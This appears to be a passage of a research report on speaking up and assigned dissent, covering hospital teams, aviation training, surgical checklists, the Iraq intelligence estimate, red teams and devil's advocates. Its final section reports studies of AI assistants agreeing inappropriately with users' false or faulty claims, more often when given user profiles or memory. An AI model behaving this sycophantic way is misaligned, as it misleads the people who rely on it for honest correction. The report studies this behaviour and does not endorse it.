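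Edmondson came to the idea through a study of hospital nursing units in the 1990s. She expected the better teams to make fewer medication errors, but they had more errors on record. She attributed this to their members being more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. She later studied 16 hospital teams that were learning a new form of heart surgery. People spoke up more on teams where the surgeon explained why the change mattered and told the others that their contribution was essential. This correlation comes from a small sample, and surgeons who lead well may also differ in other ways.

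Experiments can isolate the effect of a leader's manner on whether people speak up. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist in a simulated operation. The surgeon used a few sentences to encourage randomly chosen students to speak up and to discourage the rest, and later made a scripted error. Of the encouraged students, 82 percent challenged the error, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged ones. Because the experiment had no neutral surgeon, it cannot show how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement.

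These percentages can't be taken as the rate at which real staff challenge real surgeons. The students' careers did not depend on this surgeon's opinion of them, and actors can be easier to contradict than the people they play. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* reports that its mock physicians came across as dismissive when they were supposed to be authoritative. The staff running the sessions wondered whether this had made it easier for students to object.

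### Teaching people to speak and to listen

After Flight 173, the NTSB recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and training in participative management for captains. Airlines developed these ideas into crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and tasks, question each other and use everyone's knowledge. By 1994 the US aviation regulator was advising airlines to provide classroom teaching, regular simulator practice with a full crew, and reinforcement on the job. It warned that without repeated training, attitudes tend to return to what they were before. The NTSB also wanted some simulator sessions in which the flying pilot deliberately makes an error so that the other pilot practices catching it.

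Graded assertiveness gives junior team members a series of increasingly strong phrases, so they do not have to find the words under stress. A common version goes from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue." On Flight 173, the engineer might have begun with "I'm concerned, we have 14 minutes of fuel," and could have moved to "I'm uncomfortable" when the captain started talking about pumps.

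People also need a final step to take when their challenges are ignored. Vector's *Assertiveness in the aviation workplace* (2015), from New Zealand's aviation regulator, quotes a first officer whose captain was coming in too high and too fast. She used the airline's standard challenge phrases, but he kept ignoring her. The two-challenge rule is meant for this situation: a pilot who challenges twice and gets no adequate answer takes the controls. Hospitals have adopted a weaker form of the rule, because a nurse cannot take over an operation. A nurse whom the surgeon has ignored twice is supposed to take stronger action or call someone more senior.

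Training people to speak up has had mixed results, even in simulators. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anesthesia residents the two-challenge rule between two simulated cases, and the residents challenged their seniors more often and more effectively in the second. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practicing anesthesiologists to take a workshop on speaking up before or after a simulated case. Those who took it beforehand spoke up no more than the others.

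In aviation, Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but the reviewers could not establish that it made flying safer. The US passenger death rate fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, but some of that drop came before airlines had widely adopted the training, and aircraft and warning systems were improving over the same years.

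In accident transcripts, Noort and colleagues found that crews listened better after about 1981, when the training began, but that concerns made up a smaller share of their talk. Perhaps first officers didn't need to repeat themselves when captains listened the first time. Crews who dealt with errors well may also have avoided accidents, and so never entered the data. Both changes were strongest at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy, so the training may work less well elsewhere.

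### The surgical checklist and the evidence on deaths

Operating rooms have better data on deaths than cockpits, because patients die in surgery far more often than airliners crash. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items are routine checks, such as the patient's identity and allergies. Others address silence directly. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurses each have a turn to raise concerns, so a nurse does not have to interrupt anyone to speak up.

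Haynes and colleagues (2009) ran the first large trial in eight hospitals around the world, comparing about 3,700 patients before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 after. Major complications fell from 11 percent to 7 percent, and deaths fell by almost half. Ontario later introduced checklists in nearly all its hospitals. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations there, from three months each before and after the change, and found no significant difference in deaths or complications.

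Two other studies had comparison groups. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in two Norwegian hospitals department by department, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, but the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a US program for veterans' hospitals that taught surgical teams crew resource management, including briefings and checklists.

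| Study | What changed | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Checklist, 8 hospitals worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Checklist, 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Checklist, 2 hospitals in Norway | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Neily and colleagues | Team training, 74 US veterans' hospitals | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Neily and colleagues | No training yet, 34 US veterans' hospitals | 1.5% | 1.4% |

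The Ontario result is consistent with anything from a reduction of about 20 percent in the odds of death to a slight increase, so it does not prove that checklists are useless. But it rules out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw, though a smaller share of Ontario's patients were dying to begin with. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, argued at the time that the checklist had probably failed there because teams did not really use it. This is plausible, because a team can tick every box without anyone paying attention. But the same argument could excuse any bad result unless someone has watched the teams at work.

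In the veterans' hospitals where teams had training, deaths fell by 18 percent. But those hospitals started with higher death rates than the untrained ones and ended level with them, so some of the improvement may be an unusually high rate returning to normal.

Even a real fall in deaths would not show that people had begun to speak up. In the eight-hospital trial, staff also became much better at giving antibiotics on time, which prevents infections whether or not nurses feel free to contradict surgeons. There is fairly good evidence, at least from simulations, that leaders and training can change what people say, and some evidence that checklists reduce harm. But the evidence that patients survive because a junior person voiced a doubt is mostly individual cases and common sense.

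### Doubts that are already in the room

In the survey by Bienefeld and Grote, crew members who had a doubt kept it to themselves about half the time. This suggests that people often have doubts but don't voice them, so better training in spotting errors may not be the main remedy. The survey cannot show how many errors nobody noticed, so it cannot establish whether silence is a more common problem than missing the error. The accident transcripts also show that voicing a doubt can achieve very little if it comes late, as a hint, or to someone who is busy with something else.

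A person already inclined to keep quiet needs little reason to do so. The nurse in the invented case might keep his doubt about the tablet to himself just because the surgeon looks rushed.

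## How do intelligence agencies organize dissent, and does assigned dissent work?

Intelligence agencies can record doubts in writing, which lets analysts register them without interrupting anyone. In the United States, a National Intelligence Estimate gives the intelligence agencies' joint view on a question such as another state's weapons. Representatives of the agencies review a draft together, and those who fail to persuade the others may add a written dissent to the final text. The estimate produced in October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, included several correct dissents but was still wrong on nearly every important point.

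### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

The National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left alone. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, the intelligence agencies learned of these attempts in March 2001 and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment.

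The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for a small artillery rocket. Iraq had declared such a rocket to international inspectors in 1996, and that rocket's tubes had the same dimensions and material. But the Army's conventional weapons experts called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident.

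| Judgment in the estimate | Who dissented | Dissenting view | What investigators concluded after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | State Department | The evidence was inadequate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
| The tubes were for centrifuges | State and Energy Departments | They were more likely for rockets | Rockets were the best explanation |
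| Small drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons | Air Force | Other missions were more likely | The estimate was wrong |
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Nobody | None | Iraq had no significant stockpiles |

The State Department's dissent came from its small Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). The first paragraph of the estimate's summary gave the majority view on nuclear weapons, and a note in brackets sent readers to INR's alternative view at the end. A hurried reader could easily have stopped before reaching that view. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reproduces the passage, in which INR wrote that Iraq's activities did not add up to "a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons.

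A written dissent also doesn't show the reader which agency knows most about the subject. A senior intelligence official later complained that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, even on subjects where one agency had far more expertise. When the agencies met to discuss the tubes, the ones that intercept communications and study satellite images sided with the CIA. A reader who counted agencies would have seen the government's centrifuge experts, who worked at the Energy Department, outnumbered on whether the tubes were for centrifuges.

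The Energy Department dissented only in part, rejecting the main evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program but accepting that conclusion on other grounds. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) suspects political motives and quotes a senior intelligence officer's remark that this position "made sense politically but not substantively." An analyst also said the department had not wanted to deny, before the war, that Iraq was rebuilding. If so, the department withheld part of its dissent. However, a technical note from the department's Office of Intelligence, *Iraq* (2002), had already combined the same two views ten days before the first draft of the estimate went out, so the department did not invent the compromise in the meeting.

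The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed anyone's analysis. The Carnegie Endowment objected that the same agencies, using the same methods, had written more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001. The discovery of the tubes explains some of the change, though it came more than a year before the estimate. Analysts denied bending their judgments, but the commission could hardly establish what they would have written if nobody had been preparing for a war.

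### Assumptions that nobody tested

The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, but it criticized analysts for letting a hypothesis become one that had "hardened into a presumption." Analysts began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story, and by the same reasoning it could have dismissed anything Iraq said against the theory.

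A Senate inquiry had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 and described the agencies' shared assumption as groupthink, Janis's term. Even officers who collected information from human sources were told to find out where Iraq kept its weapons and how much it was producing, but not whether it had any. The inquiry also found that doubts in one office did not always prompt a check in another. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that by October 2002 INR analysts believed that documents about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were probably fake. The CIA did not obtain and examine the documents, which turned out to be forgeries, until well after they became available.

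The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks instead of the usual three to six months, and they skipped the standard review by outside experts. Three departments recorded different views in the document itself, yet a senior official of the council that oversaw the work later said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus" because nobody held a different view.

The CIA asked contractors to analyze the tubes. The contractors worked only from information the CIA gave them, heard from no other agency and finished in a day. The Senate inquiry saw this as a way to justify the existing view. An outside opinion is a weak test if the people under review choose all the evidence.

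### Institutions that assign someone to disagree

A system for recording dissent does nothing when everyone agrees, as the agencies did about chemical and biological weapons. One remedy is assigned dissent, in which a person objects because that is their role. Dissent from someone who holds the view is called authentic. The Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the Church gave up the traditional post in 1983 and later heard from a sincere opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, when it considered Mother Teresa.

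Israel's military intelligence service created a devil's advocate unit after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. The service had clung to a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. The unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely." Its experienced officers write papers against the service's own assessments and can send them directly to the head of the service. The unit still existed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise. That failure shows that a disastrous assumption can survive even with a permanent critic in place, but it does not prove the unit useless, because the public record does not show how many mistakes the unit has prevented.

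Many organizations use a red team, a group charged with attacking a plan or judgment to find its faults. The CIA's Red Cell is a looser version. George Tenet, then the agency's director, set it up within days of the September 11, 2001, attacks to write unconventional, thought-provoking papers. Some describe how a situation looks to a foreign government, or what would follow if a common belief were false. The papers do not represent the agency's official judgment, which gives the writers more freedom but makes their work easy to ignore.

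The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate, but the Senate inquiry found that nobody had used a red team, a devil's advocate or any similar procedure to question whether Iraq had active weapons programs. People are most likely to ask for a critic when they already suspect a mistake, so critics who work only on request may never review the judgments everyone feels sure of.

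To make such checks routine, Congress mandated structured analytic techniques in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*). These techniques are set procedures for questioning assumptions and weighing evidence, and had previously been largely optional.

### Team B and the errors of a rival team

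In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts write rival estimates of Soviet forces using the agency's secret material. The best-known panel, called Team B, was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and examined Soviet strategic aims. Its members were assigned the role of dissenters, but their dissent was authentic because they already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat.

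Team B made at least one criticism worth hearing, that CIA analysts tended to assume Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But it exaggerated the threat, predicting that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Analysts writing about Iraq a generation later made the same mistake when they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

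Team B did give the CIA a different view, which is what advocates of red teams want. But the organizers had chosen critics who all leaned the same way, and no comparable panel argued that the CIA was overestimating the threat. A director who reads two opposed reports still has to decide which is better supported, and may prefer the one that fits the politics of the time.

### Authentic dissent against a devil's advocate

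Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate can substitute for someone who really disagrees. The first-person account in Spirituality & Health describes two experiments. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Nemeth's team had chosen a case in which everyone would favor a low sum. All the messages participants received were prewritten.

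Some participants saw only messages that agreed with them. Others read arguments for a high sum from a supposed group member, who either believed the arguments or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Both dissenters made the same arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position.

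This result is worrying for anyone who appoints a critic, because it suggests that doing so can help people defend what they already believe. But the comparison was between a devil's advocate and authentic dissent, so it does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than having nobody object.

The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether listeners were reacting to uncertainty about what the advocate really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted objections. In one version, the accomplice was an authentic dissenter. In the other three, the accomplice played devil's advocate, and the group knew that the advocate agreed with the objections, knew that the advocate disagreed, or did not know the advocate's view. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they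 could.

Authentic dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate. Those versions did not differ reliably, even though the advocate was known to believe the objections in one and to reject them in another.

Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of ideas people produced rather than whether a group avoided a mistake. The fixed script also removed some advantages that a sincere dissenter usually has. An Energy Department engineer who believes a tube is wrong for a centrifuge can answer follow-up questions, while a colleague whose manager assigned the role an hour earlier may run out of things to say.

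*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment on the search for information, which is closer to analysts' work. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members initially favored the same option, and in others one member differed from the other two. Half the conditions also included a devil's advocate. Groups normally prefer to read material that supports their current choice. A real difference of opinion did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and the paper identifies the group's confidence as an important part of the explanation.

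In a review of this research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that assigning a devil's advocate still reduced the bias toward supporting information, though less than genuine dissent did. For a manager whose team already agrees, that reduction matters more than the comparison with genuine dissent, because she can appoint a devil's advocate but cannot make a colleague sincerely disagree.

Authentic and assigned dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. Three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The tendency fell when group members had started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps having a devil's advocate made the member who really disagreed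 feel permitted to continue, or made the others listen for longer. If so, appointing one would help most where someone already has a doubt, as the nurse in the invented case does.

### Experiments in which assigned dissent improved decisions

Management researchers have found more favorable results for assigned dissent, partly because they compare a devil's advocate with ordinary consensus discussion, whereas Nemeth compared one with a sincere opponent. David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups using structured dissent produced better recommendations on a business case than consensus groups. Some of the dissent groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which one side must also propose a rival plan based on different assumptions.

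Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential effects of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers who did strategic planning. Both forms of structured dissent again led to better decisions than consensus, and the managers reported reconsidering their assumptions more. They also became faster and made better decisions as they gained experience with the methods. A team's first session with a devil's advocate may therefore be a poor test of what it could do with practice.

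Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with those its members had made alone. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their best individual member, but consensus groups did not. It is unclear which of the two methods is better. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between them, while *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made better choices.

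Despite these gains, members of the structured-dissent groups accepted their group's decision less readily. A strategy department may be able to tolerate that, but a surgical team has to carry out its decision together within minutes. An anesthetist who still doubts the plan may carry it out with less commitment or watch the patient more closely, and the business cases cannot show which is more likely.

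The instructions given to the critic could matter as much as sincerity. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions. Roberto (2012) reports that the researchers told the advocate to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. Asking "what else do we know about these tablets?" may bring out facts that colleagues hold. Nemeth's accomplices had to argue for a fixed position, and there were no hidden facts for them to find.

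Together, the experiments suggest that authentic dissent helps groups most, assigned dissent helps less, and easy agreement helps least. This ranking is rough because it combines studies that measured different things, and it may not hold for every kind of decision. It still fits the results better than the claim that devil's advocates do not work.

### Why sincerity might matter

A sincere objection is evidence of a flaw even before anyone considers the argument behind it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its plan has a serious flaw, and a careful colleague would object 60 percent of the time if the flaw were there and 10 percent of the time if it were not. When this colleague objects, the chance of a flaw rises to 60 percent. A devil's advocate would object in either case, so only the argument can change the team's 20 percent estimate.

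This can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2001 experiment some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed the objections and still did not respond as they did to an authentic dissenter. The remaining difference was that someone had asked the advocate to speak. A person who objects without being asked risks annoying the group, and listeners may judge how serious the doubt is by that risk.

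Another reason, Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. They have no hope of changing the advocate's mind, so they have less reason to look for an argument that would. Listeners might treat an AI told to play devil's advocate the same way. All these explanations came after the results, and the experiments did not distinguish between them.

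### Structured techniques and the tests of competing hypotheses

Some techniques are meant to make each analyst do the work of a dissenter. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst discards evidence that fits all the explanations and favors the one with the least evidence against it.

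For the Iraqi tubes, one column might have been "centrifuges" and another "rockets." The CIA's analysts thought it suspicious that Iraq bought goods through front companies, but Iraq also did so for legitimate imports. That evidence fits both columns, so analysts using ACH would have removed it. The tubes matched rockets that Iraq had already declared, which would have counted against centrifuges. Their unusually strict manufacturing standards would have counted against rockets, though analysts could still have argued about how much.

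Heuer's own description of the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process." Mandel and colleagues tested that claim on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just received their organization's ACH training. Each analyst estimated the chances that a captured man belonged to each of four invented tribes, using the tribes' sizes and 12 facts about him. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from the numbers.

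The ACH group was off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained group by 21, a difference that could have been due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. ACH made analysts much better at recognizing which facts were informative, but this did not make their conclusions more accurate.

One problem with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is that its scores ignore the evidence supporting each explanation. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, four items strongly support an explanation and one strongly contradicts it. That explanation scores worse than one with almost no support and one mild contradiction. Ignoring support would make sense if one contrary fact could rule out an explanation, but intelligence evidence is rarely that decisive.

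Most of the analysts trained in ACH also did not apply it as written. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, reviewed the same 50 people's worksheets and found that only 5 of the 25 ACH analysts based their conclusion solely on contrary evidence, as the method requires. Only 3 took account of how common each tribe was, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Nine of the 25 ACH analysts and 8 of 24 untrained ones picked the most likely tribe. The study arguably tested half a day of training rather than ACH itself, though that is the training this organization gave its analysts.

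Later experiments also found no benefit from ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* found no support for the claim that it improves probability judgments. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people trained in assessing witnesses to evaluate a child's allegation of abuse. They told each participant that the defense, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them. Participants working for the defense gave more weight to evidence against the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers, and ACH did not reduce this difference. The comparison group used the standard German method, which also requires alternative explanations, so ACH had less room to improve on it than on unaided judgment.

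Other structured methods may do better. In one web-based experiment, participants who used a flexible procedure reasoned better than those who worked unaided or used a technique with a fixed order of steps. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, argues that structured techniques have concentrated on psychological bias and neglected errors of inference.

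A statistical method helped Mandel's analysts much more than ACH did. The researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaged the answers of all 50. This cut the average error by 61 percent, and most of the benefit of averaging came from combining two or three people. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. It would have done little for the agencies' views on Iraq's chemical weapons, because they all made the same mistake.

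### What remains unknown about professional red teams

None of these experiments tested a professional red team. Nemeth's accomplices typed prepared lines to strangers for part of a day. A red team at an intelligence agency may have weeks to work, access to secret files and a leader who has to read its report. Its members can also find new evidence, unlike a devil's advocate in a laboratory, who can only argue about the information the group already has.

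Longer work could also make the dissent more sincere. In the same interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth describes an exercise in which people spend several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as an organization can get without a real dissenter. Otzipka and Volbert's study offers some indirect support, since just learning who had hired them affected how mock witnesses weighed the evidence. Sincerity could also make a red team unreliable, because members who come to believe their assigned case may stop noticing its faults, as Team B's members did with a case they had believed from the start.

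A proper test of assigned dissent would assign red teams at random to some of an agency's judgments, leave others to ordinary review, and compare years later how often each group was right. Agencies could do this with forecasts that have clear outcomes, though secrecy would make the results hard for outsiders to examine. The test should also record what leaders did with the criticism, because a good red team that everyone ignored would otherwise look the same as a bad one.

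A red team can do some of its work without sincerely disagreeing. The 2002 estimate judged that Iraq had up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it made in the past year. That judgment rested largely on a belief that Iraq was moving chemical weapons around, and that belief rested largely on sightings of a particular kind of tanker truck. A red team could have traced the judgment back to the truck sightings even if every member was sure that Iraq had the weapons.

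## Do assistants that know their user agree too readily?

An AI assistant could do some of a red team's work, such as tracing a judgment back to its evidence, and it has no career to risk by objecting. It would help the nurse in the invented case only if it told him when he was wrong. Many language models often fail to do that, and giving them a description of the user usually makes them worse at it, though how much worse varies widely.

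### Why counting agreement gives the wrong answer

The simplest tests use questions with known answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small language models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's wrong answer. The models chose that wrong answer 63.7 percent of the time on average.

Much of what people tell an assistant is true, however. Suppose the nurse makes ten statements to his assistant in a week and eight are correct. An assistant that confirms all ten is wrong twice, while one that disputes all ten is wrong eight times. Ranking the two by how rarely they agree would put the less accurate one first.

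In the Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used another language model to grade the replies. It labeled each claim, for example as valid, unsupported, contested or a personal experience that nobody else can check, then rated the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply that did not challenge a claim that needed correction counted as inappropriate agreement.

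This method can catch unstated agreement. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that the science is "complex and still debated." This counts as implicit agreement because it treats a settled question as open.

The grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 replies. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that most of the judges considered acceptable, so the study's absolute rates are probably a little high. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because the same grader scored them all.

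### What a user profile changed in 14 models

The Meta team tested personalization with 3,298 messages that encourage an assistant to agree. A language model wrote them in the voices of 953 invented people. In one, a high school student has built a college application essay around the claim that gender-inclusive housing lowers rates of mental health crises. The essay is due in three days, and the student thinks the statistic came from an advocacy group. A good reply would point out that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

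With no information about the user, the 14 models agreed inappropriately about 22 percent of the time. A one-paragraph profile of the supposed writer, placed directly before the message, raised this by 6.97 percentage points, to about 29 percent. A profile of a very different person made no reliable difference overall. The matching profile raised the rate in every model, as these six illustrate:

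| Model | Inappropriate agreement, no profile | With matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. After 32,000 tokens (more than 20,000 words) of unrelated math, science and coding, it raised inappropriate agreement by 3.87 points. After an equally long conversation with the same invented person, the increase was only 1.82 points, perhaps because the conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained. The technical conversation alone slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, so length itself did not make the models more agreeable.

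This weakening may not help the nurse much. If he opens a new chat the evening before the operation, the software may place his profile right next to his first question, the arrangement that had the largest effect in the study.

The user's manner made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but with 14 percent of those whose writers invited it. On average, the profile raised inappropriate agreement about as much when agreeing could cause serious harm (6.99 points) as when the likely harm was moderate (6.94 points).

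None of the test messages made a claim that was simply correct, so a model that objected to everything would have scored almost perfectly. The results therefore cannot show whether a profile also made models more willing to back users who were right, which is the support the nurse needs if he suspects that the tablet was the blood thinner. The Meta team also thinks the effects it measured are probably larger than those in ordinary use, because the invented people express their preferences more plainly and consistently than real people do.

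### Two possible causes in training

Companies train assistants partly on comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they chose. If people prefer flattery, the model could learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked for this preference in three public datasets, grading more than 41,000 examples in which the user had made a claim.

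People favored the more validating answer, but only modestly. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators from five countries. In many cases, the user deserved the agreement. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

In one troubling exception, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Community Alignment's annotators favored the less validating one by 2.3 points. A company might therefore get a more or less flattering model depending on whom it asks and how it words the task. The Meta team didn't train any models on these choices, so the size of that effect is unknown. A model trained on sound choices could also become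 too agreeable, because it may learn that agreeing is rewarded even if most of the agreement in its training is deserved.

Companies also use language models to grade answers during training, and these models follow written instructions called rubrics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

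The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such rubrics in separate runs, and on 20 others that rewarded the opposite qualities. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the first set and 36.9 percent with the second, a gap that had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to reward agreement, and values chosen at random pushed the model in both directions. The experiment shows that careless grading instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often companies write such instructions.

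Both causes would make a model agree with anyone, so they do not explain why information about the user makes the problem worse. *OP-Bench* suggests a possible explanation by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text while composing an answer. After adjusting for length, the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory software also retrieved memories unrelated to the question. Attention is only indirect evidence of what caused an answer, but the same tests also found large changes in the answers. On a 100-point scale for resisting users' false factual claims, GPT-4o Mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory software.

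### Tests with real users' histories

Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, so that they could test models on real users rather than invented ones. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on topics ranging from coursework to recipes. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a short memory profile made from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts.

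The conflicts came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged each original poster to be in the wrong. Each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. The forum's verdict is less certain than the answer to an exam question, but it gives some reason to think these users deserved criticism.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Estimated change with full history | Estimated change with memory profile |
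|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The increases from memory profiles are much larger than Meta's average of seven points. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues paired each profile with an instruction to personalize the answer. They suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. They could not test the memory features in commercial chatbots directly, so it is unclear which instructions those products use or how strongly the instructions affect the answers.

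GPT 5.1 was an exception. It did not become measurably more agreeable when given a user's history, though even without any information about the user it failed to suggest any fault in 41 percent of cases. Llama 4 Scout was another exception, becoming more agreeable even after long factual conversations unrelated to the student. Its results are also less reliable, because it produced gibberish with some of the histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

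Jain and colleagues separately tested whether models slanted their explanations of political topics toward the student's views. A student's history alone did not produce a slant in the two models tested. Explanations moved toward the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the student said the model had inferred those views accurately. This kind of sycophancy could therefore increase as an assistant learns more about its user, as the nurse's assistant would from a year of his complaints about cancellations.

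### More independent as an adviser, less as a peer?

Knowing the user can also make a model more willing to question them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared the replies of nine models with and without a description of an invented user. Another model judged which reply in each pair was warmer, more hesitant or more accepting of the user's assumptions. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized reply half the time.

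When users asked for personal advice, the personalized replies were usually warmer and less direct, but the judge found them more accepting of the user's framing in only 27 percent of pairs. Knowing something about the user seems to have helped the models question the problem as stated. For example, a model might tell someone who asks how to avoid regretting big purchases that the real problem is buying on impulse. On moral conflicts, the description of the user made replies warmer but did not change how much they blamed the user.

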